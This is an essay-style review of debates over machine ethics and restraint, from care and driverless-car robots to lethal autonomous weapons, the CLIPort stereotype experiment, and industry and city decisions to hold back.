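Preventing harm is a better reason, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people already make dangerous machines safer without giving them ethics. A lift door has a sensor that stops it from closing on people, a lawn mower has a guard that keeps its blades away from them, and an oven has a light that warns when the stovetop is hot. People also limit where they use dangerous machines, and do not normally use barbecues indoors or chainsaws in nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a robot designed not to hurt people should be called "safe" rather than "moral", and they quote the roboticist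 Noel Sharkey, who called the word "moral" a linguistic "trojan horse". The word encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them, which may help its maker sell it.

Safety and morality can come apart, however. Fossa imagines a patient who is gravely weakened by illness but thinks clearly, and who depends on a robot to feed her. She decides to stop eating, and the robot carries on feeding her without causing any physical injury. The robot is safe, but it may still be doing her a wrong. Formosa and Ryan say that safety is not enough in cases like these:

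- The robot would allow harm by doing nothing, as when somebody falls into a river.
- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would when medicine is scarce.
- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse her medicine.

Even then, they think the robot should make the judgement only if passing it to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

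These cases show that a designer has to think about more than collisions, but not that the robot itself has to reason about ethics. An engineer could program the feeding robot to stop whenever a competent patient refuses food, and a nurse could judge whether the patient is competent. That would make the robot an implicit ethical agent, like Moor's cash machine. Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, argues that a machine working in a limited domain never needs explicit moral reasoning. He would have driverless cars comply with the law in a crash instead of reasoning about ethics. So the lift door is too simple a model for a robot that looks after people, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that people can often settle the moral question in advance.

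Their complaint about the label also still holds. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They call this a very simple artificial moral agent, and think engineers could probably build one already. A buyer who hears that a car is a moral agent will expect it to do much more than compare two numbers.

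Machine ethicists also argue that robots are becoming too complex for designers to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that the designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may have no idea what move it will make next, but this endangers nobody because it only plays Go. Robbins later called this kind of restriction "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone in the kitchen as a humanoid robot holding a plate might.

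Formosa and Ryan reply that the equivalent box for a driverless car would be a zone with special road signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Confining the cars to such zones would leave everyone elsewhere with human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan consider more dangerous. Cars inside could still break down in front of one another, and people or animals could still get in. Limits on use therefore have drawbacks, but some are much more serious than others. A city would give up a lot by closing roads to everyone except driverless cars, while a care home gives up very little by sending its linen robot out only at night.

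Even machine ethicists disagree about whether moral machines would win public trust. Winfield doubts it, and notes that nobody will know without field trials. He would rather give an elderly person a robot that can explain in plain language why it just did something, and what it would do if she fell. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust counts neither for nor against these machines. They observe that a bomb that might not explode when it detects a child is harder to predict than one that always explodes, even if people would prefer the first.

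Another proposed benefit is that a moral robot would refuse to let people misuse it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask who decides what counts as misuse. For example, a breathalyser in a car could stop a woman who has been drinking at home from driving away to escape her partner's violence. An elderly man might ask his robot for a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely calls misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines, since people can misuse almost any object. Whether the robot should fetch the wine depends largely on whether its job is to protect the man's health or to do physical tasks for him.

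Formosa and Ryan reply that a car that can consider the woman's situation is better than one that cannot. That is true, but an emergency override would also let her drive away. Winfield adds that an ethical program creates its own opportunity for misuse. He and a colleague made an ethical robot aggressive by changing less than one line of code.

Machine ethicists hope to learn about morality by trying to program it. Of the reasons for building ethical machines, this one holds up best against criticism, but it has the least to do with protecting anyone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason, because emotion and irrelevant details of the situation strongly influence people's reasoning. But as Formosa and Ryan point out, the Andersons claim that one of their programs drew from experts' judgements a principle of medical ethics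 that nobody had explicitly stated before. Winfield also does this work as science while remaining sceptical about using such robots in the real world. Researchers can learn all this in a laboratory, so the hope of learning about morality gives companies no reason to sell ethical machines.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would still allow that research. They propose a moratorium only on commercialising robots that "claim" to have ethical reasoning skills. A maker could not sell a care robot advertised as ethical, but could sell the same robot without that claim. They say that autonomous robots can and should work in places where lives are at stake, and their own remedies for harm include technological fixes such as sensors and guards. They make a good case that machine ethics is often safety under a grander name, but they are not arguing against building the robots.

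### More responsible robots and less responsible people

The remaining reason to build ethical machines is that they might judge better than people, who get tired, lose their tempers and favour their own group. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that judging "better" requires a standard of moral truth, which philosophers do not agree on, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan think they can answer without a theory of moral truth. They say that a driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, while a car could have time to take moral considerations into account, which is better than ignoring them. That seems right if the car weighs the considerations well, but a car that carefully follows a bad rule can do more damage than a driver acting on instinct.

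Formosa and Ryan take the loss of moral skill more seriously than Poulsen does. He compares the worry to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful. Formosa and Ryan accept that there is a danger, particularly in care work, but think people could keep their moral skills through relationships, literature and even video games. They say it would be perverse to refuse better decisions just so that people can go on making worse ones.

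The political scientist Charles Rubin had already asked whether better decisions were the right thing to want from a machine. In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility*, Rubin (2011) doubts that people gain anything by "making robots more responsible so that we can be less responsible". He compares Wallach and Allen's book, and the work of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, with *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by Karel Čapek that gave robots their name. Domin, who runs the robot factory, wants to free people from work and from depending on one another. Rubin sees a contradiction, because Domin takes responsibility for changing all of human life in order to let people be irresponsible. The robots eventually kill everyone but one man, but Rubin thinks the revolt only makes obvious that they would have been in charge even if Domin's plan had succeeded.

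His argument holds even if machines never revolt. People want machines to act responsibly because they expect to hand responsibilities over to them. Each job they give up makes it easier to imagine giving up the next, and the better the machines work, the more people depend on them. People already depend on cars and power stations, but they still decide where to travel and what to use the electricity for, whereas a moral machine would make decisions of that kind.

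Rubin also sees a difficulty in the hope that machines will be morally superior. If they learn morality from ordinary people, they will inherit those people's confusion. If they become much wiser, their decisions will sometimes look wrong, and nobody will be able to tell a mistake from wisdom that people are too limited to follow. People would then feel pressure to defer to the machines for the same reasons they built them.

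Formosa and Ryan partly answer this by suggesting that the law can make manufacturers or owners responsible for what a machine does, much as a dog's owner is responsible for the dog even though nobody fully controls it. That would settle who is liable, but Rubin worries about what happens to people who no longer have to decide. Neely thinks people are unlikely to hand over all their moral decisions, since she does not hand over all her arithmetic to a calculator. But few people with a calculator still do long division by hand, so her comparison is less reassuring than she intends.

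Rubin's evidence is a play, however, and he admits that things need not end so badly. His argument is most useful for asking which robot jobs take moral decisions away from the staff. Carrying linen does not, but deciding whether to call a resident's daughter in the night does, even if the robot usually decides well.

### Whether to build the system at all

Critics of biased software have made the clearest case that fixing a system can hide the choice of whether to build it. In a 2018 essay called *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argue that work on removing bias draws attention away from whether people should build these systems at all. Suppose a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with darker faces. Engineers can train it on more images of darker faces until the error rates match. This makes the people it used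 to misidentify easier to watch, without anyone having asked whether they want to be watched.

In a 2019 paper, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Andrew Selbst and colleagues named one version of this mistake the "solutionism trap", the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. The care home's managers fall into it if they compare several robots with each other but never with another member of staff. Weinberg argued for technological fixes by comparing them with attempts to change people's behaviour, a comparison that a designer in the trap no longer makes.

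Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin made the point through satire the same year. *A Mulching Proposal* presents a system that selects elderly people and turns them into nutritious slurry. Keyes and colleagues solemnly assess it for fairness, accountability and transparency, the criteria many researchers then used to judge algorithms, and propose improvements under each. With these changes, the system meets the criteria but still kills elderly people.

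This proves that a system can pass such tests and still be monstrous, but not that the people who run the tests stop noticing. Wallach himself openly named restraint as the alternative to moral machines. Formosa and Ryan say that concerns about robots designed to kill people in war give reason either to ban them outright or to think very carefully before deploying them. Machine ethics could still distract governments and the public from restraint, but nobody can settle whether it does by reading what machine ethicists intended, because the question is about its effects.

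The distraction may also start within companies. In a comment on Allen's essay in *The Future of Moral Machines*, an engineer who had run a department for more than thirty years predicted that company lawyers and public relations consultants would decide these matters, not engineers or philosophers. They would do so by asking how a product affected liability and sales. If he is right, an ethics program can help a company release a robot without anyone having asked an ethicist whether the company should.

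### When a technological fix deserves the name

It would be just as much of a mistake to treat every fix as an illusion. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed a way to tell them apart in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, which appeared in the journal Nature in 2008. Their conditions are roughly these:

1. The technology itself largely contains the link between cause and effect that turns the problem into the solution.
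2. People can judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists, instead of having to invent one.

Vaccines are their example of success. The protection comes from the vaccine itself, so it works in very different clinics. Nothing comparable exists for teaching children to read, because much depends on the teacher, the school and the home.

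A sensor on a lift door meets all three conditions. The door closes on people because the motor has no signal that someone is in the way, and the sensor provides one. It works even for careless passengers, so no one has to change their attitude. Anybody can tell whether it has worked, because everyone agrees that a door should not crush an arm. Lift doors, motors and sensors already exist, so engineers can gradually make them more reliable.

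A weapon that judges proportionality must apply the rule in international humanitarian law that forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Its software can estimate the blast, but civilian deaths also depend on which targets a commander selects, how important the commander says they are, and whether the army chooses to fight in a crowded town. The software therefore covers only a small part of what causes those deaths.

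There is also no uncontroversial way to tell whether it has worked. Two honest officers can agree that a strike killed four civilians and destroyed a bridge, but disagree about whether four was too many. Arkin's ethical governor offers a technical procedure for weighing civilian harm against military gain, but the values in its table of acceptable damage were invented. Better computers would not supply the real values, because those depend on how much weight people give to civilian lives.

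A more modest device, such as software that stops a missile from hitting a hospital at a known location, does better. The software itself would do most of what is needed to prevent the harm, and people could check whether the hospital was still standing. This suggests judging the parts of an "ethical" weapon separately, because a part that passes these tests can make one that fails seem more credible.

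Sarewitz and Nelson's conditions apply once somebody has chosen the problem. A machine that turns old people into slurry might meet them very well if its buyers had defined the problem as the cost of care. The conditions help show whether a fix will work, but people still have to decide whether they want what it does.

### The promise of humane weapons

Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, describes the most confident form of the argument for AI weapons. She writes that at an AI conference in Washington in 2024, a panel from the armed forces, government and the defence industry said future wars would be devastating and incredibly lethal, but also precise and humane because of AI weapons. In her reconstruction, the panel reasoned that responsible powers need these weapons to deter irresponsible ones, and will use them responsibly if they must. One panellist, the chief executive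 of a company that makes AI for offensive targeting, said that the peace activists were really the pro-war activists, and "we're the peace activists!"

Schwarz thinks such talk is possible because military ethics has turned into a technical process. The question of how many innocent people an army may kill becomes a calculation of collateral damage, a step in a workflow. Experts then focus on the ethical problems that look solvable and neglect others, such as how people will live together after a war. Schwarz sees ethics as something people practise in their relations with one another, and she thinks those who decide to kill should have to feel the weight of the decision. In her view, AI weapons work against this because they operate too fast for anyone to deliberate and present a human being as an object on a screen.

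Schwarz's essay is more convincing about the language than about the weapons. A calculation can save lives, and a commander who agonises over a strike may still order it. If a more accurate missile spares a family that an older one would have killed, that family will care little whether the officer thought of ethics as a practice or a process. The boast about precision is partly a testable claim, but Schwarz does not compare civilian deaths with and without AI targeting.

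But testing one strike at a time would miss her point about speed and scale. Suppose a new system halves the number of civilians killed in each strike but also lets an army strike three times as often. Each strike is more humane, but total civilian deaths rise by 50%. An ethical governor would not detect this increase, because it evaluates one proposed attack at a time. Someone outside the machine would have to limit the number of attacks.

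## The case for slowing or halting harmful systems

Many objections to ethical robots would no longer apply if engineers built a good enough one. Some arguments for restraint would still hold, and others apply before anyone knows whether such a robot is possible. Robert Sparrow, Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro did much to develop these arguments as they apply to armed robots. All three helped to found ICRAC and want a prohibition, but they give different reasons, and Sparrow concedes several points that campaigners often rely on.

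### Who has to prove that a robot is safe

Colin Allen put the burden of proof on the critics of moral machines. People who favour restraint usually put it on the maker instead. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The robot could do grave harm, and nobody can undo some kinds of harm, such as a death.
2. Nobody yet knows how likely that harm is.
3. The maker chooses to create the risk, expects to gain from it and knows most about the machine, while many of the people at risk had no say.
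4. The maker should therefore show that the robot is safe enough before releasing it.

Drug companies already work under such a rule, since they must run trials before selling a new medicine. The law of war has a weaker version. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. This puts the burden on the state that wants the weapon, but also lets that state decide whether the weapon is lawful.

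In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) doubts that reviews under Article 36 will catch autonomous robots in time, because a robot that can find and follow people is not a weapon until somebody arms it, and arming it may be a simple addition. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reads the article more broadly. He thinks an army that puts an approved weapon under automatic targeting has adopted a new method of warfare and must review that too. Even on Asaro's reading, a review does little good once the government has paid for the system, so Sharkey wants lawyers to advise early enough to stop an expensive programme.

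Putting the burden of proof on the maker can keep a robot out of use when using it would save lives, as may be the case with driverless cars. No one can prove that a machine will never hurt somebody, so a rule requiring such proof would have kept lifts out of buildings. It makes more sense to require more proof when the possible harm is worse and harder to reverse. A care home can try its linen robot at night for a month and stop if something goes wrong. A government that sends armed robots into a town may be unable to undo the harm, so the argument for putting the burden on the maker is much stronger for weapons than for household machines.

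### Decisions that people should not hand over

Asaro separates two questions that Arkin conflates when he compares robots with soldiers. One is whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions well enough, which researchers might settle by testing it. The other is whether a machine should make them at all. Asaro thinks it should not. He argues that to be legitimate, a killing in war must not be arbitrary, which requires a person to consider the particular case with reason and compassion and to take responsibility for the decision. He concludes that because a machine cannot do this, people have a duty not to let one start using lethal force on its own, however few mistakes it makes.

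Asaro illustrates the kind of judgement he means with guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which explain when civilians lose their protection by joining the fighting. The civilian's actions must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. A soldier watching a man load crates onto a lorry near the front would have to work out what is in the crates, who will use it and how soon. Asaro points out that the Red Cross calls these conditions guidelines, not rules, because they help a person through several layers of interpretation.

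He makes a similar point about courts. Defendants have a right to argue that a rule does not fit their case, and to have another person consider the argument. A program that issued verdicts would take that right away, even if most of its verdicts were correct.

If software could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro would have armies use it to advise soldiers. He also notes that a soldier who operates a robot by remote control is already out of danger, and so has less reason to panic. This is a good reply to Arkin's best argument, which is that an autonomous robot need not fire in self-defence. A remotely operated robot need not do so either. But Asaro does not think that putting a person somewhere in the process is enough. Someone with little training and no time to think, who approves targets from a list on a screen, may be no better than an automaton.

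The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, complain that people either accept a principle like this or they don't. Asaro answers that the law of war already contains it, because it requires human combatants to weigh and consider what they do. But the people who wrote that law had only human combatants to write for. Its wording is evidence that they took human judgement for granted, but that doesn't establish that it would be wrong to do without it.

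Asaro's position is harder to defend if soldiers who overrule the software are usually mistaken. Some civilians would then die because the decision was left to soldiers. Asaro seems committed to accepting this, since he says that no level of performance would justify replacing the human being. The compromise, a system that only advises, is also least practical where armies most want autonomy. An enemy can jam the link to a remote operator, a submarine has to stay silent to avoid detection, and air combat may become too fast for anyone to consider advice.

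### What Sparrow concedes, and his argument from respect

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, also wants a ban, but thinks critics have underestimated the case for letting weapons choose their own targets. He agrees with them about using such weapons in towns and against insurgents, where a robot would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and know that in some places men carry guns as a matter of honour and that an old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on. He does not expect computers to be able to do this in the foreseeable future.

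He thinks the critics' claim that robots could never tell military from civilian targets "simply looks false" at sea, in the air and against tanks. There are few civilians under the ocean, and warships, aircraft and tanks have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. He says robots may even prove more reliable than people there. A robot would still struggle to recognise a crew that had surrendered, or a ship too badly damaged to fight. Even so, he rejects the charge that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature.

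His own objection is about respect. He takes it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons and not merely as part of a situation. A soldier who asks whether a man is a combatant acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be attacked. If a robot selects the man as a target, nobody seems to have considered him at all.

Sparrow then objects that this argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, and officers already kill people they know nothing about. They fire cruise missiles at map coordinates a thousand kilometres away and lay mines that kill whoever steps on them.

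Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes it no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead, and what counts as contempt depends partly on social convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that may kill people, and takes it to mean that most people think using such robots treats the victims like vermin. He admits that resting the case on convention makes it "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer", but he thinks it is still strong enough to justify a treaty.

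Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, argue that Sparrow has found no real difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that people already accept. They think sending robots is compatible with respect if an army could rightly send soldiers and the robots would kill fewer civilians. This is persuasive because Sparrow is mostly concerned with respect for enemy fighters, and an army also owes respect to the civilians around them. His argument also depends on people continuing to feel as they do about armed robots. If they got used to them, as they have to cruise missiles, much of his case would no longer hold.

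### Somebody to answer for the harm

A more practical reason for restraint is that somebody must answer for a wrongful death. Sharkey points out that a robot can't be held to account, and that it is hard to say who should be held responsible instead. It could be the commander who sent the robot, the programmer, the manufacturer or the official who decided to buy it, and any of them might claim that someone had tampered with the machine. He thinks more civilians will die if nobody fears punishment.

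Anderson and Waxman reply that putting people on trial afterwards is only one way to make armies obey the law, and that insisting on it may block machines that would have reduced harm to civilians. Sharkey answers that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability is never moral. But governments can create such a chain by deciding in advance who is liable, much as Formosa and Ryan suggest for driverless cars. Sparrow once argued that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility, but now says this argument is controversial and probably assumes a richer kind of autonomy than some planned weapons will have.

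Armed forces have already accepted the principle of human responsibility on paper. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, NATO's principles require "clear human responsibility". The US Department of Defense directive, reissued in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force. Practice may differ. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, describes accountability for the autonomous weapons now in use as murky and spread across programmers, commanders and manufacturers.

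It is easy to name someone as responsible, but it is unfair to blame an officer for an attack she could neither foresee nor stop. Asaro says that engineers act unethically if they deliberately design a system in which no person is responsible. Governments therefore have good reason to reject any weapon that leaves its commander without enough information, time or control, but this argument does not rule out a weapon whose commander has enough of all three.

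### Whether robot warfare is avoidable

These arguments would be pointless if nobody could stop the machines. Sharkey took the word "evitable", meaning avoidable, from the title of a story by Asimov. He thinks the language researchers use to describe robots is one of the main obstacles to a ban, because it leads officials to expect a technological fix that doesn't exist.

Sharkey's main example is the "guilt" in Arkin's software, a number that rises whenever people tell the system it has committed an ethical violation. Once the number passes a set limit, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat that a court orders the owner of a freezing care home to install. Nobody, he writes, would call the thermostat ethical. He suggests calling the number a "weapons disabler" instead of guilt. A politician hearing that name would probably find the device useful, but would be less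 likely to believe that the robot had a conscience.

Asaro argues against Anderson and Waxman, who treat the gradual arrival of autonomous weapons as certain. He says inventions look inevitable only in hindsight. Many people failed to sell electric light before someone succeeded, and the light bulb spread only because companies also built power networks. Electric cars had existed for a century when he was writing, yet few people thought drivers would inevitably switch to them. People can also invent something and then decline to use it. He calls talk of inevitability pernicious because it shuts down discussion of whether anyone should want the weapons.

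Asaro wrote in 2012 that autonomous weapons did not exist. Armed forces have since deployed them in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, according to GIGA. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. In its 2025 security strategy, the Trump administration promises that America will dominate in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

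So the hope of stopping these weapons before anyone had them has failed. But nothing since has disproved Asaro's more modest claim that governments could ban weapons already in use. A government could, for example, keep Bullfrog, a gun that shoots down drones, while banning guns that hunt people. Sharkey himself raised the main difficulty when he asked, if one state gains a strong advantage from these weapons, what will stop another from copying them when it is about to lose a war.

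### An experiment with faces on blocks

Apart from work on military robots, the clearest call for restraint based on a robotics experiment comes from Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*. They would halt the development of robots that act on stereotypes, whatever the makers claim about them, whereas Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted to halt only the sale of robots whose makers claim they are ethical.

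They tested CLIPort, a published system for controlling a robot arm. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions. CLIP turns each picture and each phrase into a list of numbers, and the more similar the two lists are, the better the match. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images from the internet, which contain a great deal of racism and pornography. CLIPort uses the numbers CLIP produces from a command such as "pack the blue ball in the brown box" to help decide what to pick up and where to put it.

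Hundt and colleagues ran the system in a simulator. In each trial, they put two blocks in front of the arm, each with a passport-style photograph of a different person on all its sides. The photographs came from a database of people who had consented to research use of their images and had stated their own race and sex. The researchers then gave the arm one of 62 commands, most of the form "pack the [word] block in the brown box". The words included "doctor", "criminal", "homemaker", the names of races and religions, and several slurs. The arm could make up to three moves.

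Over 1.3 million trials, the robot put blocks with men's faces in the box about 50 per cent of the time, and blocks with women's faces about 40 per cent. The widest gap, of nearly 12 percentage points, was between Asian men and Black women. The robot chose a Black man's block about 10 per cent more often when asked for a "criminal" than when asked for a "person". It chose Latino men about 10 per cent more often for "janitor", and women of every group less often for "doctor".

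Hundt and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 27 of the 28 comparisons between groups, and they count any such difference as a malignant stereotype. With so many trials, even a gap of less than one point can be statistically significant, so the size of the larger gaps and their match with familiar prejudices matter more than the number of significant differences.

Hundt and colleagues think that retraining the model to choose every group equally often would not be enough. The "criminal" command, for example, has no right block to choose, because nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. A robot that picked Black and white men equally often would still be judging character by faces. The researchers say it is best not to build a program that does this.

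They also argue that engineers could never finish the repairs. A model trained on much of the internet can encounter any command and any kind of person, which is more than engineers can check. Even if a model showed no differences in this experiment, that would not prove it ready for use.

To make the case for stopping, they compared the working robot with a switched-off one. The switched-off robot never acted on an improper command, whereas the working one avoided doing so in only 33 per cent of trials. They wrote that, as far as they knew, no existing method would let a robot refuse such a command outright, so the 33 per cent probably reflects trials in which it failed to pack a block. The comparison is a little unfair, since a switched-off robot packs no boxes either, but it shows that researchers who measure only how many tasks a robot completes will never count a refusal as a success.

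They recommend pausing, reworking or even winding down robot-learning methods that act out stereotypes or cause other harm, until someone can prove the results "safe, effective, and just". They compare this to other safety work, where a failure at any stage of testing is a reason to stop and find the cause. They think a system that fails in simulation should not be tested on a physical robot.

If nobody can check everything that a general model might do, nobody can prove that a robot relying on one is safe, and the recommended pause becomes a ban. Hundt and colleagues offer an alternative by suggesting that developers restrict a robot to a range of tasks small enough to audit, so in practice they are asking for narrow robots instead of general ones.

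The experiment cannot show how often a robot in a home or warehouse would do any of this. Hundt and colleagues tested one system, with a gripper that never failed, and gave it commands that few customers would use. Their categories of race were American, and the database offered people only two choices of sex. They suggest that a warehouse robot might fail to recognise packages with Black women's faces on them, or that a toy robot might pass over a Black doctor doll, but they observed neither. They did show that a prejudice in the vision model can affect which object a robot picks up.

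*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) returns to some of the same researchers' concerns and acknowledges that the block task was far from what robots usually do around people. It therefore tests language models on more ordinary decisions, such as how close a robot should come to someone and whom it should help, and calls for routine risk assessments. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) tested a model of the same general type as CLIP for associations between men's or women's faces and phrases about jobs, and reported the result in their title, *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*.

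The field did not pause. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, write that general models now do the reasoning for teams of robots. They tested one of Google's robotics models on real encounters between people and robots, and it was better than an older general-purpose model at noticing a robot's errors but worse at detailed social judgements. They warn that if every robot in a team relies on the same model, one mistaken perception could affect many decisions. However, developers can now use a language model to check a command against a written constitution and refuse it, a method that Hundt and colleagues lacked.

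### Companies and cities that held back

Some robot makers have chosen restraint without a law requiring it. On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter. According to Michigan Tech's *leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), they promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and said "we will not support others to do so". The Robot Report notes that people had already turned some of these companies' robots into weapons and posted videos of them.

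The companies had a commercial motive as well as a moral one. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that the public would accept these machines only if it could trust them (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). He also asked for laws against misuse, which suggests he did not expect a promise to be enough. The companies did not object to technologies that governments already used for defence and policing. They could refuse to help a customer fit a gun to a robot, but they had little power over the robot once they had sold it.

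The six companies' pledge did not bind their competitors either. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, sells four-legged robots to armed forces, and arms manufacturers have fitted guns to them. The company's chief executive said it would not dictate how government customers used the machines. By 1 December, as Michigan Tech reported, a Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped into place by a drone.

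On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted to let the police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme emergencies. The police said they did not plan to arm the robots with guns but might send one in with an explosive charge, as the Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. A week later, after protests, the supervisors barred the police from using robots to kill and sent the question back to a committee, which left them free to reconsider it. The police kept their robots for jobs such as inspecting suspected bombs.

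Asaro's argument would not have settled the matter, because an officer would have decided whether to set off the charge, and everyone would have known whom to hold responsible. Opponents in San Francisco were more worried that the police would kill more readily if they could do it from a distance. An ethics program in the robot would not have addressed that worry, but the supervisors could address it by changing a few lines of policy, and they gave up little by doing so.

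## Proposals that combine limits with technical safeguards

Wendell Wallach, the co-author of *Moral Machines*, supports a broad ban on weapons that choose whom to kill. He told Shelton (2016), in *Shaping tomorrow's smart machines*, that engineers can build machines that take moral considerations into account in a very limited setting. Moral judgement across many settings would require consciousness and other capabilities that nobody yet knows how to build. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, supports a moratorium on the robots that would carry it. Susan and Michael Anderson would not let machines make some decisions.

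These proposals ban some machines and allow others if they meet a condition. How well this works depends largely on who sets the condition and who certifies that a machine has met it, and most of the proposals are vague about both.

### Arkin's moratorium

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin backs the moratorium that Christof Heyns had just proposed to the United Nations. He wants armed robots to meet international standards before any army considers deploying them. He calls a ban premature because research may show that robots protect civilians better than soldiers do.

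A robot would meet Arkin's standard if it followed international humanitarian law better than human soldiers do, without performing its mission any worse. He doesn't think soldiers follow the law especially well. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and Arkin cites the view that under stress they fitted new information to what they already believed. He argues that robots need not make that mistake. But they would have to recognise targets on the spot and notice when somebody is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. He expects robots to outperform soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations where they work alongside people.

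It is unclear which soldiers he has in mind. A robot might do better than frightened conscripts at a checkpoint and worse than an experienced crew with time to think. The comparison would also require knowing how often soldiers break the law in similar situations. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Wallach doubts that anyone could collect convincing figures. He writes that researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers, but that records of combat accidents are much harder to get, though he allows that realistic simulations might help.

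The requirement that the mission should not suffer can also conflict with Arkin's view that a robot should hold its fire whenever it is unsure. Such a robot will sometimes let an enemy escape, and an army could then say that the robot had failed the test.

It is also unclear how the moratorium would end. Heyns wanted to halt testing as well as use, which would make it hard to gather the evidence that Arkin's standard requires. Arkin wants research to continue and suggests the UN and the Red Cross as places to discuss standards. He also says existing law forbids these weapons until they can distinguish civilians from combatants and keep civilian harm proportionate. But under Article 36 each state reviews its own weapons, so on that reading each government would decide when the moratorium ended in its own country. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which Arkin and Heyns both regard as a kind of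 moratorium, has the same weakness, because the department that might want the weapons also approves them.

Arkin finds it hard to imagine states agreeing to a moratorium unless someone shows that the weapons clearly break the law of war. He thinks a ban would be unenforceable, citing a pope's ban on the crossbow in 1139. A moratorium would be similarly hard to enforce while it lasted. However, he would not oppose removing these weapons from the battlefield if international society wanted that.

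### Wallach's ban with exceptions

A moratorium can also end on a fixed date. Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, wrote that the Pentagon should have declared a five-year moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons. This would have given the United States time to discuss the law with its allies and shown defence contractors that they had no ready buyer. A fixed period ends without anyone having to certify anything, but it can end before the problem is solved. Wallach expected little from the idea. He noted that nobody thought precise autonomous weapons would be available within five years anyway, and he doubted that the halt would reassure other countries.

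He had more confidence in a principle that machines should not make decisions that harm people. He wanted the American president to declare that this principle was already part of the law of war, and hoped that NATO and then other states would follow. He called it speculative to expect, as some did, that robots would become more moral than soldiers, and said that the idea should not be tested in war.

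After a UN meeting in Geneva in April 2016, he worked these ideas into a ten-point plan:

1. Begin with a moral principle that many states can support, that only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about people, instead of a precise definition of autonomy.
2. Insist that a designated person approve each lethal attack in real time. Giving the order in advance, or watching a system that can act without approval, is not enough.
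3. Petition heads of state to declare that lethal autonomous weapons violate existing humanitarian law.
4. Review borderline cases to work out when a weapon merely carries out a commander's intention.
5. Stress that some of these weapons will act unpredictably and that most will be difficult or impossible to test adequately.
6. Start with cases that nearly every state would ban, such as autonomous weapons that can launch nuclear warheads.
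7. Accept necessary exceptions, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles.
8. Expect new technology to justify further exceptions, perhaps for robots that protect refugees or attack only unmanned submarines.
9. Use the unacceptable weapons to campaign for a broad ban, with a mechanism for adding exceptions.
10. Make whoever seeks and uses an exception responsible for keeping the weapon under control and for answering for what it does.

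Wallach's plan allows for better technology without relying on it. If Arkin's robots ever worked as he hopes, their owners could apply for an exception. Until then the weapons would stay illegal, and nobody would have to prove they were dangerous.

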